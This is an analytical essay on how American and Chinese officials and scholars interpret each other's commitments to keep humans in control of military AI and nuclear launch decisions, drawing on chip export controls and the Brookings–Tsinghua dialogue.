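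Some of what Chinese officers write for each other supports their government's public position. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at the same Georgetown centre, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that many defence experts doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. Gregory Allen met Chinese officials and scholars in 2018 and reported in a study for the Center for a New American Security that many of them worried about an AI arms race. He also noted that a Chinese company was selling armed drones abroad and advertising their autonomous functions, and that an executive at a large state arms maker expected future battlefields without human fighters. Chinese experts' concern about AI therefore seems genuine, but it has not stopped China from developing or exporting the kinds of weapons that worry them.

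### How Chinese analysts read American pledges

Chinese analysts tend to judge American promises on AI by American policy on chips. An argument that Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made before the current dispute helps explain why. He argued that American strategists look for threats, meaning an enemy with the capability and intention to attack, while Chinese strategists look more broadly for challenges to national security. The most persistent of these challenges is technological backwardness, summed up in the Chinese saying that those who lag behind get beaten. On that view, a ban on selling advanced chips to China matters more than a promise not to automate nuclear launch, because the ban harms China every day and the promise addresses a remote danger.

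American officials have said and done much to support this reading. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, including advanced chips, and three weeks later the government imposed sweeping export controls. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House sought a "decisive and enduring" advantage. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

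Judged by the four types of cost, the export controls are a strong signal because they lose American companies money. In April 2025, when Washington began to require licences for a chip Nvidia had designed for China, the company expected to write off about $5.5 billion. A government that did not care about its lead in AI would be unlikely to impose such losses on its own industry. But the controls do not show whether an American president would let a machine launch missiles. A state can try to stay ahead in AI and still keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, as the last two administrations have promised to do.

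American policy has also been less consistent than the Chinese reading suggests. Trump allowed sales of the H200, which in November was still the most capable chip China could buy. Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce because Beijing preferred to build up its own suppliers. If he is right, Beijing is now partly responsible for the technological separation it complains about.

Chinese officials also contrast American talk about human control with the American refusal to promise no first use. The United States does refuse, but the two promises deal with different dangers. Human control would still let a president order a nuclear first strike, and a no-first-use pledge would not prevent a machine from starting a retaliatory strike against an attack that never happened. Beijing's argument is a good reason to want more from Washington, but it gives little reason to doubt that Washington wants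 people to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing seems to have conceded this by accepting the Lima sentence.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

American and Chinese specialists have been able to check these readings with each other in private. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a regular dialogue on AI and national security. It is a "track two" dialogue, in which scholars and former officials take part without speaking for their governments.

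In December 2020 two leading participants, John Allen and Fu Ying, published paired essays in the magazine *Noema*. Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings, and Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Tsinghua centre. They wrote about which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how people should oversee such weapons. Fu wanted states to prohibit systems that assist military decisions if nobody could be held responsible for the risks. Her proposal goes further than anything the two governments agreed later, because it would cover some of the software that advises commanders as well as the weapons themselves.

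The participants have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The argument over "super intelligence" shows why this is useful. Without agreed definitions, two officials can endorse the same sentence and discover in a crisis that they were referring to different systems.

Nothing shows that the dialogue led to the Lima sentence. The Biden administration had its own reasons to ask for it, and the two governments negotiated it directly. The dialogue also makes opinion on both sides look somewhat more trusting than it is, because people who think the other country's promises are worthless are less likely to spend years discussing them. It is best used as evidence that such discussion was feasible. Four years before Lima, well-connected people in both capitals could already discuss human control over weapons in some detail, so the later official disagreements did not result from an inability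 to understand each other's concepts.

### Where each side misreads the other

Events from Seoul to Lima showed that American analysts have been too quick to infer China's intentions when it does not sign a statement. A better test of those intentions is whether Beijing will accept the same substance in a text it helped write.

Americans could also misread China's nuclear build-up. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2024 that Chinese leaders want a larger arsenal partly for political reasons, because they think visible strength will persuade a hostile United States to accept China's rise. If he is right, the new silos are evidence of how threatened Xi feels, but not of whether he would let software decide to fire. Xi has good reason not to, since he has spent his time in office tightening the party's control over the army.

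Chinese readers may mistake American hostility to international regulation for an intention to remove people from military decisions. Washington voted against UN resolutions on military AI, and Trump has mocked fears about the technology. Yet the same administration told the nuclear non-proliferation conference in May 2026 that a human would stay in the loop. Chinese analysts have better reasons to doubt that promise, namely that the new text is vaguely worded and that the June memorandum replaced the internal rules that supported it.

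Some of this may become clearer in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time, because the tariff truce and planned cuts in import duties on about $30 billion of goods are still unsettled. The G20 is unlikely to produce a pledge because, Stan reports, the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Better evidence would come from what each government publishes about the bilateral meeting, and from the action plan that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to write. If Beijing publishes a statement attributed to Xi about human involvement in military action, it will provide the confirmation that Bessent's account lacks. If the plan covers AI but contains no such statement, the most likely explanation will be that Bessent described an exchange of views as an agreement.
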